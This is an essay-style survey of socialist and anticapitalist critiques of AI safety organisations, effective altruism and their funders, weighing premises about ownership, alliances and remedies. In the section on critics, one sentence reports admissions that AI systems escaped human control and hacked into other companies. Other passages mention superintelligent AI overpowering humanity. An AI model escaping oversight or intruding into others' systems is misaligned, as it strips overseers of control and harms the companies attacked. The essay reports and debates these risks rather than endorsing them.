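# Left and anticapitalist critiques of AI safety and existential-risk institutions

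## The institutions, their left critics and the argument between them

AI safety organisations are research groups, charities, campaigns and company teams whose stated purpose is to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them concentrate on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of their worry is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Socialists, Marxists and other critics of capitalism object that these organisations blame the technology for a danger that comes from the economic system. The anticapitalists among these critics want to replace private ownership and production for profit, whereas reformers would regulate them.

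For years the two sides rarely engaged with each other. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) still found the left "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone. In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known democratic socialist in the United States, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Within weeks he drew attacks from scholars who thought the threat was imaginary and from Marxists who thought his AI policy served capital.

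### The institutions

Much of the money and many of the staff in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its longtermist wing holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term existential risk in 2002. Another philosopher, Alice Crary (2026), ties the term's origin to transhumanism, the hope that genetic engineering, AI and nanotechnology will carry people beyond the human condition. On her reading, Bostrom feared that humanity would lose its chance to become posthuman. Many people who use the term today simply mean extinction, so this history is a better argument against the founders than against worrying about extinction.

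The critics aim at five kinds of institution:

- University centres study the risks and advise governments. One is the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge.
- Grant-makers pay for much of the work. The largest, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025; most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.
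- Campaign groups lobby and organise. The Future of Life Institute is an example, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, himself warns of power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines".
- Technical nonprofits do research outside the companies. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is one, and it also published the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of several AI companies signed.
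- Companies with a safety mission build the technology themselves. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic on that basis, and it sells a chatbot called Claude.

A criticism that fits one of these institutions may not apply to another. Anthropic sells AI, so the profit motive affects it directly. A Cambridge programme can be linked to capital only through its donors, its researchers' careers or the ways others use its research, and a critic who alleges such a link has to provide evidence for it.

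### Who owns a chatbot

Private property in the means of production is private ownership of what is needed to produce things, such as a data centre full of chips, as distinct from personal belongings such as a student's laptop. OpenAI, for example, owns ChatGPT's underlying model, the vast file of numbers that turns a question into an answer, and decides who may use it and at what price. It runs the model largely on chips owned by other companies, including Microsoft. Demarty (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing*, a long article for the British communist paper Weekly Worker, points out that many of the key ideas behind such systems were already current in the 1970s and 1980s, but researchers lacked computing power. By the end of the 2000s enormous pools of it existed, mostly held by firms such as Amazon and Google.

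Generative-AI models learn from books, journalism, code and forum posts that millions of people wrote, nearly all of them for other purposes. Matthew Butterick, who describes himself in *Extinction-level capitalism* as a self-employed author, designer, programmer and lawyer, learned in 2022 that generative-AI companies had his works in their training datasets. Salaried engineers built the models, and contract workers, often on low pay in poorer countries, labelled text and rated answers. Neither the writers nor the raters acquired a share in the product.

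Commodification means turning something into a good made or held for sale. A programmer who once explained a bug to a stranger on a public forum did so as a favour, but that explanation now helps to make a service that OpenAI sells to individuals by monthly subscription and to businesses by metered access. Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, an essay for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, argues that work is often commodified before it is automated. Clients were already ordering pictures from freelance artists by sending a short description and paying for the result, just as people now do with image generators.

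OpenAI also faces market competition from Google and Anthropic, which sell close substitutes for ChatGPT. If OpenAI spent another six months testing a model, its customers and investors could go elsewhere, whatever its executives believed about the risks. Demarty called ChatGPT a loss leader in 2025, and a company in that position depends on investors who expect profits later.

### The critique as an argument

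The left critique becomes easier to examine as three premises with names:

1. *The ownership premise.* The main danger from AI comes from private ownership of the means of production and from competition for profit.
2. *The alliance premise.* AI safety organisations accept that ownership and competition, and ally themselves with people who benefit from them.
3. *The remedy premise.* A remedy that leaves private ownership and competition for profit in place cannot remove the danger.

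If all three premises hold, these organisations' programmes cannot achieve their goals, and only systemic change, meaning change to society's basic economic and political institutions, can. This argument is a reconstruction from pieces the critics supply, often while arguing about something else. Each of the eight cases, from effective altruism to the coalition politics of 2026, tests one or more of the premises.

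The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which speaks for the Trotskyist Socialist Equality Party, states the ownership and remedy premises almost in full. It criticises a bill that Sanders announced in June 2026, which would give the federal government a 50 per cent stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other large AI companies. The site objects that the same executives and investors would go on running these companies for profit, and that the government would gain a financial interest in propping up their value. It wants workers to expropriate the companies and run them as public utilities. The article hardly mentions safety organisations. The alliance premise comes from other critics, such as the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, a guest on *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's (2026) podcast on AI hype. Maréchal complains that effective altruists are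 pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, and that progressives in Washington accept them as friends because both groups dislike the technology companies. She also thinks the extinction scenario is nonsense, a view that is incompatible with most versions of the full argument.

The ownership premise is stronger for some dangers than for others. Butterick fears that AI working exactly as intended will concentrate capital and corrode liberal democracy. The premise is most plausible here, because the harm lies in who gains. It is harder to apply to loss of control over a superintelligent system. Ownership and competition can explain why companies hurry, and Lovely reports that they cut corners on safety to win market share. But he also quotes a position paper in which leading researchers concede that nobody knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex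 values, and a publicly owned laboratory would face the same technical problem.

Some history also supports opponents of the premise. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without private shareholders. Krist WM partly concedes the point in *The Gamble*, an essay for the British anti-authoritarian group Plan C, which treats Stalin's five-year plans and Mao's Great Leap Forward as attempts by "red" elites to compete in a global technological race. If rivalry between states can produce the same recklessness, abolishing private property in one country would not end it. A Marxist can answer that the leading developers today are still companies, and that companies can more easily than governments leave others to bear the damage from a disaster. That answer supports a weaker premise, that capitalism makes the danger worse, which gives much less support to the claim that only socialism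 will help.

The remedy premise depends on what "remove" means. American regulators took lead out of petrol and left the oil companies in private hands. Krist WM accepts that states often impose rules against the wishes of particular capitalists to keep the whole system stable. Someone who wants inspections, liability or a ban on certain systems can therefore agree that the profit motive would survive and still expect the danger to shrink. The anticapitalist has to show that AI differs from lead, perhaps because the companies are richer, the potential gains are larger or governments want the technology for war. The World Socialist Web Site makes the military argument at length, but uses it to oppose state shareholding, and the argument does not settle whether a state could enforce a ban.

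The force of the alliance premise depends largely on whether reform can work. Safety campaigns often build cross-class coalitions, which join workers' organisations with employers, wealthy donors or parties that defend them. If reform can work, a rich ally is useful and the campaign can negotiate what it concedes in return, but if reform cannot work, the ally is helping to prolong the system that produces the threat.

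### Claims that come apart

Writers on the left often conflate three further claims: that capitalism causes the danger, that present harms deserve priority, and that the institutions serve the interests of capital. A person can hold any one and reject the other two.

Lovely titles a section of his article "Capitalism Makes It Worse", but he takes extinction seriously and reports the reply that "AI causes harm now" and "AI could end the world" are compatible statements. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, puts present and near-future problems first because, it argues, highly capable models already need urgent governance. It also takes long-term risks seriously, and its reasoning does not depend on opposing private ownership. On the charge of serving capital, The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, carried the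 complaint that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed rules under which only firms rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. A free-market economist with no concern about algorithmic bias could make the same complaint, since economists of that school have long suspected incumbents of welcoming regulation.

The claim about causes is a premise of the reconstructed argument, but the claim that present harms take priority is not. A Marxist who expects superintelligence next year does not need the second claim. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections written from the safety side, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) answer that present harms and existential risk only appear to compete for attention, and that work on safe machines helps with both. But legislators' time and donors' money are limited, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in 2022 that some people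 who work on long-term policy tend to ignore or minimise immediate problems. Even so, there is little evidence that work on existential risk crowds out work on present harms. Bender and Hanna cite the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, but only one of the nine sessions dealt entirely with existential risk.

"Serving the interests of capital" can describe a motive, a source of funds or an unintended effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the Cambridge programme, told the online magazine Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot running interference for Big Tech. The insult grants that he is sincere, so to support it a critic would have to show that his work helped the companies do something they could not have done as easily without it.

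### The critics

Revolutionary Marxist parties agree on expropriation but differ on the dangers of AI. The Communist Party of Australia (Marxist-Leninist), or CPA (M-L), accepts that superintelligence might end humanity and offers socialist revolution as the only solution. In *Will AI destroy capitalism?*, a broadcast from another revolutionary group, Alizadeh and Weston focus on the stock-market bubble, unemployment and the deskilling of the middle class. Demarty, writing in September 2025, finds talk of superintelligence "a little silly" and attributes the excitement to investors who need a new boom. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders's office could point to admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies. These incidents fall well short of superintelligence, but they make the subject harder to dismiss.

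Socialist magazines publish several positions. Villarreal rejects both apocalyptic and utopian predictions and expects class struggle to decide how the technology develops. In the Current Affairs interview *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely explains why the companies cannot regulate themselves. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, concludes that managing the risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. The World Socialist Web Site criticizes Jacobin's editors, counting them among those who defuse working-class anger before it can become a political force.

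Anarchists and autonomists, who rely on people organising themselves rather than on parties or governments, also distrust that programme. Krist WM doesn't expect markets or states to provide security and puts his hope in mutual aid and networks of solidarity. His essay largely leaves open how such networks would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

Post-growth economists, who doubt that rich societies should keep increasing output, enter the debate mostly through other writers who cite them. In *AI, Marxism & productive forces*, a 2023 essay in Links, the socialist activist Michael Pröbsting draws on three writers close to them, Kohei Saito, Fred Magdoff and John Bellamy Foster, who hold that capitalism selects technologies for profit and growth and so shapes them from the start. They write about the environment, and Pröbsting extends their argument to AI, which he sees as a productive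 force turning destructive under private property. He treats the experts' extinction statement as a serious warning. If he is right, a change of owner may not be enough, because private ownership has already shaped the technology. *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, makes this point against socialists who treat technology as neutral and ready for use once better institutions exist.

Critical technology scholars study how technical systems distribute power and harm, and not all of them are anticapitalists. Emily Bender is a linguist, Alex Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Maréchal describes her cause as democracy and human rights. They object that talk of runaway machines shifts responsibility away from the people who build, deploy and profit from AI. They also object that it makes the product seem more impressive. The scholar Lee Vinsel calls criticism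 with this effect "criti-hype". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is an academic review of the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, from early 2026, accuses the left of dismissing AI as glorified autocomplete and so giving up its say over the technology. The accusation fits Bender, whose work is the article's main example, and several literary magazines, but it poorly describes Pröbsting, Lovely and the Australian Marxist-Leninists.

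### Disagreement among safety advocates

The safety side has no common politics either. Anthropic's founders chose to compete in the market they worried about. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, told Lovely that governments should criminalise efforts to build AI that is designed to have its own self-interest and could overpower humanity. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy endorse the view that any progress is bad if it brings dangerous systems closer without helping to make them safe, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's business.

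The institutions differ over method as much as over markets. Some work through officials and expert bodies. Bareis and colleagues record that in October 2024 Bengio was chosen to chair one of the European Commission's working groups on a code of practice for AI. The Future of Life Institute has turned to mass politics. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition ratified in New Orleans, condemns a corporate "race to replace" human beings, and Aguirre presents it as the guide for a movement of ordinary Americans. Party labels predict little about who sides with whom. Jacobin's reviewer, following Lovely, notes that Elon Musk has been on the same side as the Service Employees International Union, against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the right-wing investor Marc Andreessen.

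## Effective altruism and the charge that it leaves capitalism alone

Effective altruism started as a way of getting more out of charity. Around 2009 two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, pledged to give away most of their future earnings and looked for where the money would do the most good. The movement's early favourites included mosquito nets and deworming tablets, which are cheap and backed by good evidence. Critics on the left complained that effective altruists treated the symptoms of poverty and ignored its economic causes. Philosophers call this the systemic-change objection or the institutional critique. It is also relevant to AI safety, because many effective altruists later applied the same reasoning to AI.

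### How the ranking led to AI

Effective altruists compare causes by three measures:

- *Scale* is the good that people would do by solving one per cent of the problem.
- *Tractability* is the share of the problem, in per cent, that one per cent more resources would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage that one extra pound adds to the resources already at work.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra pound. Neglectedness can dominate the result, since an extra £1 million doubles the budget of a field with £1 million but adds 0.01 per cent to that of a field with £10 billion. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity MacAskill co-founded, used this reasoning to rank climate change below its top priorities. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) quotes the charity's explanation that the world probably already spends over $640 billion a year on the climate.

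Extinction scores highest on scale if future people count. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan sets out the calculation in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her London Review of Books review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, using Nick Bostrom's figures. It starts from an estimate that 10⁵² people could live in the future if humanity masters interstellar travel and learns to run minds on computers. If that estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and a donation lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, the expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. Srinivasan compares the gain to a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, which is only 10²⁰ lives and so understates what these inputs yield.

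People can worry about AI without counting future generations. Garrison Lovely, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI ending the world within 50 years would make a very strong case for spending heavily to prevent it. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance means 80 million expected deaths. By 2022, the group 80,000 Hours had put AI at the top of its list of priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had moved from global poverty to AI because he thought the stakes were so high.

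### Two complaints that critics run together

Srinivasan did not think effective altruists had to defend capitalism. She wrote that people committed to doing the most good might end up supporting an anticapitalist revolution, and that they could earn money to fund radicals, as Engels did for Marx. But she objected that MacAskill's book uses the word "oppression" once and does not address debt, imperialism or the exploitation of labour. She thought its readers learned to make careful, piecemeal interventions in a world they took as given.

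Srinivasan also doubted that effective altruists' calculations could estimate the value of a revolution. MacAskill had once helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had historically become members of parliament. From that figure and a cautious guess at the resources an MP controls, he valued her candidacy at £8 million. A would-be revolutionary has no such record and would have to estimate the value of an unrecognisably different world. Srinivasan argued that as the figures become less certain, the calculation adds less to common sense.

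Her review therefore contains two claims that need separate answers. The *method claim* is that effective altruism's tools are inadequate for assessing attempts to change institutions. The *practice claim* is that effective altruists could assess and support such attempts but choose not to.

In a Current Affairs article, the magazine's editor accepts that a person could be a socialist effective altruist, but he criticizes the "actually-existing" movement for what it does in practice. *Doing Good Better* ends with four suggestions: give regularly, make a plan, join the effective altruism community and tell others about it. The list does not include union campaigns such as Fight for 15, which demanded a $15 minimum wage in the United States. The editor thinks taxing bankers would raise more money than asking them to donate. He also dislikes the advice to avoid popular causes, because a mass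 movement needs people to join something that others have already joined. The article, published shortly before ChatGPT's release, also dismisses AI risk, but its political criticism does not depend on that.

Alice Crary criticizes effective altruism's method in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She starts from what critics call measurability bias, a preference for actions whose short-term results are easy to count. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by effective altruist principles. Eight of the nine groups with its top two ratings in 2019 worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The organization explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term systemic change.

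Crary thinks better measurement would not fix this. On her view, people recognise injustice only from an engaged standpoint, with some understanding of its history and its victims' suffering. Effective altruists try to judge without taking any particular standpoint, so they lack what they need to understand a social movement. Such a movement also aims to change a society's norms, and she denies that its results obey merely causal laws. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she extends the argument to people who prioritise preventing extinction. *Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay on effective altruism's forum, comes close to her position and argues that a capitalist way of knowing limits which problems and solutions effective altruists can see.

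Crary's example supports the practice claim better than the method claim. The other two farmed-animal groups worked more on structural transformation and also got high ratings, so the evaluators were at least able to recommend such work. Her philosophical argument is harder to answer, but it goes too far. A union organiser choosing between a strike and a lawsuit also forecasts results, and an effective altruist can ask the organiser what would count as winning. Crary can still deny that winning can be measured on the same scale as the good done by mosquito nets. But if she is right, no one can say that systemic change does *more* good than nets, which most left critics want to claim.

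### The replies

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered the objection in *Effective altruists love systemic change* (2015), two months before Srinivasan's review appeared. He called the idea that effective altruists oppose systemic change "bizarre on its face", since legal, cultural or political change could turn out to be the best way to help. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy was already funding immigration and criminal justice reform, other effective altruists were promoting open borders, and several existential-risk organisations took an interest in how governments regulate new technology. He said the movement had focused on health charities early on because it started where the evidence was strongest. The movement's own answer to the question, Effective Altruism (2016), likewise treats proven health programmes as a baseline for judging more speculative work.

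Wiblin acknowledged that few effective altruists were revolutionaries. He thought history showed that sudden, dramatic change usually turns out worse than gradual improvement. He favoured mostly market-driven economies, but said he would reconsider if he found evidence that revolutions had done better than he thought.

His list shows that effective altruists work on more than bed nets. Open borders, for example, would transform labour markets across the world. But nothing on the list would change who owns the means of production, and some items, such as sending comments to government consultations, are systemic only in a very loose sense. *Systemic change*, the movement's own reference entry, describes attempts to overthrow capitalism or abolish private property as "much less common".

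In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. If a critic says that changing institutions would do more good than giving to charity, an effective altruist who finds the evidence convincing should agree and change course. To disagree with effective altruism in principle, a critic would have to recommend institutional change even where it would do less good, and few people on the left would argue that.

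Berkey also raised a practical worry in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, saying that efforts to reform whole institutions have difficulty succeeding. The interview compares the donor to a battlefield doctor, who should treat the wounded soldier in front of him and not only protest against the war. The comparison fits one doctor with one patient better than it fits a movement that advises thousands of people on their careers, because such a movement can send some of them to treat the wounded and others to oppose the war.

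Crary reports that defenders of the movement mostly admit to some measurability bias. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, for instance, want effective altruists to draw on history and on social, political and economic theory. That concession helps Berkey, since the objection becomes a request for better effective altruism. It also leaves room for the criticism in Current Affairs, because we can learn little about where the money goes from a principle that permits socialism.

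Timothy Syme's 2019 paper *Charity vs Revolution* criticizes effective altruism. In the post announcing it, *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, Syme says he restates the objection more charitably than most people do. He adds a criticism of effective altruism's claims to knowledge and a more speculative one of charity in general. A commenter asked him to call this the socialist critique, because the economist Lant Pritchett makes a version that one could fairly call neoliberal. Evidence that effective altruists neglect institutions supports Pritchett's version as well as Syme's, so a socialist still has to show that capitalism is the institution that most needs changing.

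Perhaps the most useful contribution is *Effective altruism and systemic change* (2019), by the philosopher Antonin Broi. Broi advises critics to leave the movement's core principles alone and examine two of its working assumptions: that each extra pound in a field does less good than the last, and that cheap, easy opportunities are available. Strikes show how the first assumption can mislead, since the first thousand workers to walk out may win nothing until the last thousand join them.

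A related problem arises when every donor takes the others' behaviour as fixed. Suppose two donors have £1 million each. Each can save 300 lives by funding clinics. A campaign for land reform would save 1,000 lives if both paid for it and none if only one did. Each donor expects the other to fund clinics, which makes clinics the best choice for each, and together they save 600 lives instead of 1,000. The philosopher Alexander Dietz based a version of the institutional critique on a similar problem in act-utilitarianism, the theory that judges each act by its own consequences. Broi finds Dietz's argument less promising than it seems. Effective altruists can reduce the problem by planning together, and a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year can fund both halves of a campaign by itself.

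### Pricing a revolution

Srinivasan asked how anyone would work out the expected value of becoming a revolutionary. The calculation is simple, but choosing its inputs is difficult. Every figure in the table is invented. In this example, a donor has £1 million and counts only lives saved among people alive now. The "chance" is the probability that this £1 million makes the difference between success and failure.

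| Use of £1 million | Chance | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | Certain | 200 | 200 |
| Changing the economic system, if the new system is sure to be better | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Changing the economic system, with a 40 per cent risk of equal harm | 1 in 1 million | 1 billion saved or lost | 200 |
| Preventing extinction by AI | 1 in 1 million | 8 billion | 8,000 |

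If the new system is sure to be better, the campaign saves five times as many lives on average as the nets, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. It would still match the nets if its chance of success were one in five million. But if the new system has a 60 per cent chance of saving a billion lives and a 40 per cent chance of causing a billion deaths, the average gain from success falls from 1 billion lives to 200 million, and the campaign only ties with the nets. If the chances were 55 and 45 per cent, it would save fewer lives on average than the nets.

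### Low odds and other reasons

The economic campaign has the same one-in-a-million chance of success as the AI work in the table, so a donor who funds the AI work cannot turn down the campaign on the grounds that its odds are too low.

A donor needs to know the chance that £1 million would prevent an AI catastrophe, but safety advocates often answer with the chance of the catastrophe itself. They put that well above one in a million, and many would say 10 per cent or more. Similarly, a socialist may think it fairly likely that capitalism will end this century and still accept that her own donation will hardly affect when it does.

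The existential-risk funder has a better reply, which is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. But if the ownership premise is true, and the danger from AI comes mainly from the economic system, changing that system would also reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the change would cut that risk from 10 per cent to 5. A one-in-a-million chance of bringing about the change then lowers the risk by one in 20 million. Direct safety work in the table lowers it by one in a million, twenty times as much. To match that, the socialist needs better odds for her campaign, or evidence that safety research achieves little while companies race for profit. She also needs the change to come before someone builds the dangerous system.

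The risk of making things worse is a stronger reason for caution than low odds of success. This concern underlies Wiblin's reading of history, and *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), Scott Alexander's reply to Srinivasan on his blog Slate Star Codex, shares it. Alexander later added that he did not consider it a conclusive argument and was unsure how to weigh the systemic causes he supported against those that alarmed him. The concern also applies to AI safety, where people who sincerely fear the technology have founded companies that build it. It applies to Crary's position too, since she allows that welfare reforms might hasten the end of factory farming or help to prolong it. The risk of doing harm is therefore a reason for funders to examine every proposal, not only socialist ones.

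An appeal to evidence helps the existential-risk funder even less. Trials support the use of mosquito nets, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Economic systems have changed many times, and historians can compare nationalisations, land reforms and welfare states. Some of those changes ended in famine, which counts heavily against certain kinds of revolution. A funder who considers that record too thin to act on has even less evidence for forecasting the behaviour of machines that do not yet exist.

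The remaining consideration is neglectedness. Unions, socialist parties and campaigns against poverty have had millions of members for over a century, while AI safety was a tiny field for most of its existence, so an extra person or pound probably went further there. This was a fair argument in 2015, but it has weakened as billionaires have put money into AI safety. It also depends on how broadly a cause is defined. Many people work on anticapitalist politics as a whole, but far fewer work on who should own advanced AI. And the fact that a cause already has many supporters is a reason to give it less only if returns diminish, which is the assumption Broi tells critics to examine.

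### What socialists and effective altruists share

Lovely holds both effective altruist and socialist beliefs, and told Clearer Thinking that he came to them at about the same time, after working for the consultancy McKinsey and watching Donald Trump win the presidency. He considers both movements radically egalitarian because they value a stranger's life abroad as much as a neighbour's. Effective altruists and socialists are also both troubled that people die for lack of about $5,000 while others own billions. Effective altruists conclude that the rich should give more, while socialists conclude that a society that distributes wealth this way is failing morally. Lovely thinks socialists better understand why billionaires have the wealth they do.

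He finds that effective altruism and the left differ mostly in practice. Anticapitalism is close to an axiom on the left, whereas effective altruists say they will work on any cause that does enough good. Effective altruists have relied on billionaires, whom the left distrusts, and they prefer expert fixes and quiet influence to mass politics, although some now protest outside AI companies. His description also contains the criticism that socialists who blame capitalism before looking at the evidence may overrate systemic remedies. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice versa*, who leans towards systemic change, takes this bias seriously.

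The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, told Lovely that most effective altruists credit capitalism with lifting enormous numbers of people out of poverty. Lovely replied that most of the recent reduction happened in China, which is hardly a free-market economy, and that markets can work under other kinds of ownership. He would take services such as health insurance out of the market one at a time and give workers seats on company boards. He doubts that changing everything at once often works, for much the same reason as Wiblin. This gradual approach makes socialism easier to fit into an expected-value calculation, because reformers can study Norway or Germany before they copy them. A revolutionary would object that a private company with workers on its board is still privately owned.

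### The objection that remains

The charge that effective altruism leaves capitalism alone in practice withstands the replies, though in a narrower form than Srinivasan or Current Affairs gave it. Effective altruists have backed large political reforms, but they have seldom asked whether changing who owns things would do more good than their other options. Their habit of thinking at the margin also makes collective projects look worse than they may be. Crary suspects that longtermists rank AI above climate change partly because AI looks like a problem their existing tools can address. If she is right, they would overlook remedies based on ownership for the same reason.

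This supports half of the alliance premise, that safety organisations accept private ownership and competition, but it does not show that they are wrong to do so. A foundation could answer the objection by evaluating a campaign for public ownership of AI companies as carefully as it evaluates a research grant, and publishing its estimates of the chance of success, the possible harm and the existing funding. If the results were unfavourable, socialists could dispute the estimates.

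## Existential-risk research centres and their donors

Many of the people best placed to make such estimates work in a field built by a few rich donors, who paid for its early university centres, its training schemes and most of its research grants. Critics on the left suspect that this funding also determined which questions researchers studied, and that it excluded the question of who should own AI. A list of donors is not enough to prove this, because the critics have to show that the money changed what researchers studied or concluded.

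### Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, had given the university more than £70 million, a small part of which covered a few salaries at the institute for three years. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the staff first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly with European Union money. They turned to AI in the 2010s. Elon Musk praised Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and soon became a donor. Open Philanthropy later became the largest donor.

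These supporters could not keep the Future of Humanity Institute open. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Ough describes years of friction over paperwork, hiring and Bostrom's management. Staff jokingly measured administrative work in a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it had once taken to get a small grant into the institute's account. At one point they asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which only annoyed the university.

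The donors did not control Oxford, but many of the people they funded went on to influential jobs. Some former staff set up the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jan Leike, who helped create the training method behind today's chatbots, later led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and then moved to Anthropic.

Ough's account contains one clear case of a funder setting FHI's research questions, and it was unrelated to AI. The reinsurance company Amlin paid for part of the institute's early work, so the staff had to research insurance. Later donors attached fewer conditions, but a critic can answer that donors don't need conditions if they fund people who already agree with them.

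The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with seed money from Tallinn. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity built on a soap fortune, gave the university £10 million for a sister centre on the future of intelligence. Tallinn later became an early investor in Anthropic, so he has helped to fund both research on existential risk and a company that may add to that risk.

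### Coefficient Giving's billion

FHI's largest donor, now called Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its grants. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its work on these risks reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects it to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. As recently as March 2026, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Rough public figures for the main charitable funders suggest that Coefficient supplied about 70 per cent of their AI safety grants in 2025.

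The organisation agrees with its left critics about one cause of the danger. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that competition encourages companies to spend too little on safety, because they collect the rewards of more capable AI at once while other people bear much of the risk. A socialist could begin a case for public ownership with the same argument, but Coefficient uses it to support philanthropy and wants technical and policy safeguards. The funder sees the problem in the market but leaves the ownership of the companies alone, which is close to the allegation in the alliance premise.

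### How a grant could change a field

The claimed influence begins with the choice of grantees. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for research on philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donors, helped to set up a separate project to study causes and recommend grants. They did not hire their own foundation staff to do this. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute.

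Coefficient can use blood tests to check the results of its work on lead poisoning. It has no comparable way to test whether its grants reduce the risk of global catastrophe, and says it relies more on qualitative comparisons and intermediate goals in that area. Grant-makers' own assumptions therefore have the most influence when evidence is weakest. Coefficient also accepts that philanthropy lacks the feedback that drives unprofitable companies out of business, so a mistaken funder can continue for a long time.

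Grants also open careers in AI safety. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Berger writes that alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. He also discloses that his wife works for MATS, which suggests how closely connected people in the field are, though it is not evidence of favouritism. Because MATS accepts so few applicants, they have good reason to propose topics that the selectors already value.

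Funders can also specify which topics they want studied. Coefficient's technical team published a detailed list of priority research directions in 2025 and raised its giving from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch suspect that longtermists favour dangers they can model easily. Their *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* describes a longer route to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat when it comes. They consider this about as plausible as a machine that escapes control, and say it gets far less attention. They concede that it would take empirical research to establish how common the bias is.

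Some left critics also argue, less convincingly, that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because if AI stays under control their profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. They overlook that some of the people most afraid of extinction demand a ban or a long pause, which would cost the companies a great deal.

The last step is from research to policy. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Müller and Spielkamp call this direct influence. The placement is certainly evidence of access, but to show influence they would need to identify something Heinrich did differently because Katz was there.

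Funders can change the prevailing view in a field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose that 100 young researchers want to study the dangers of AI, and that half blame those dangers on bad engineering and half on the profit motive. If a funder supports 40 from the first group and five from the second, and the rest find other work, then ten years later 89 per cent of the field will blame engineering, even though every researcher is sincere and no one has censored anyone.

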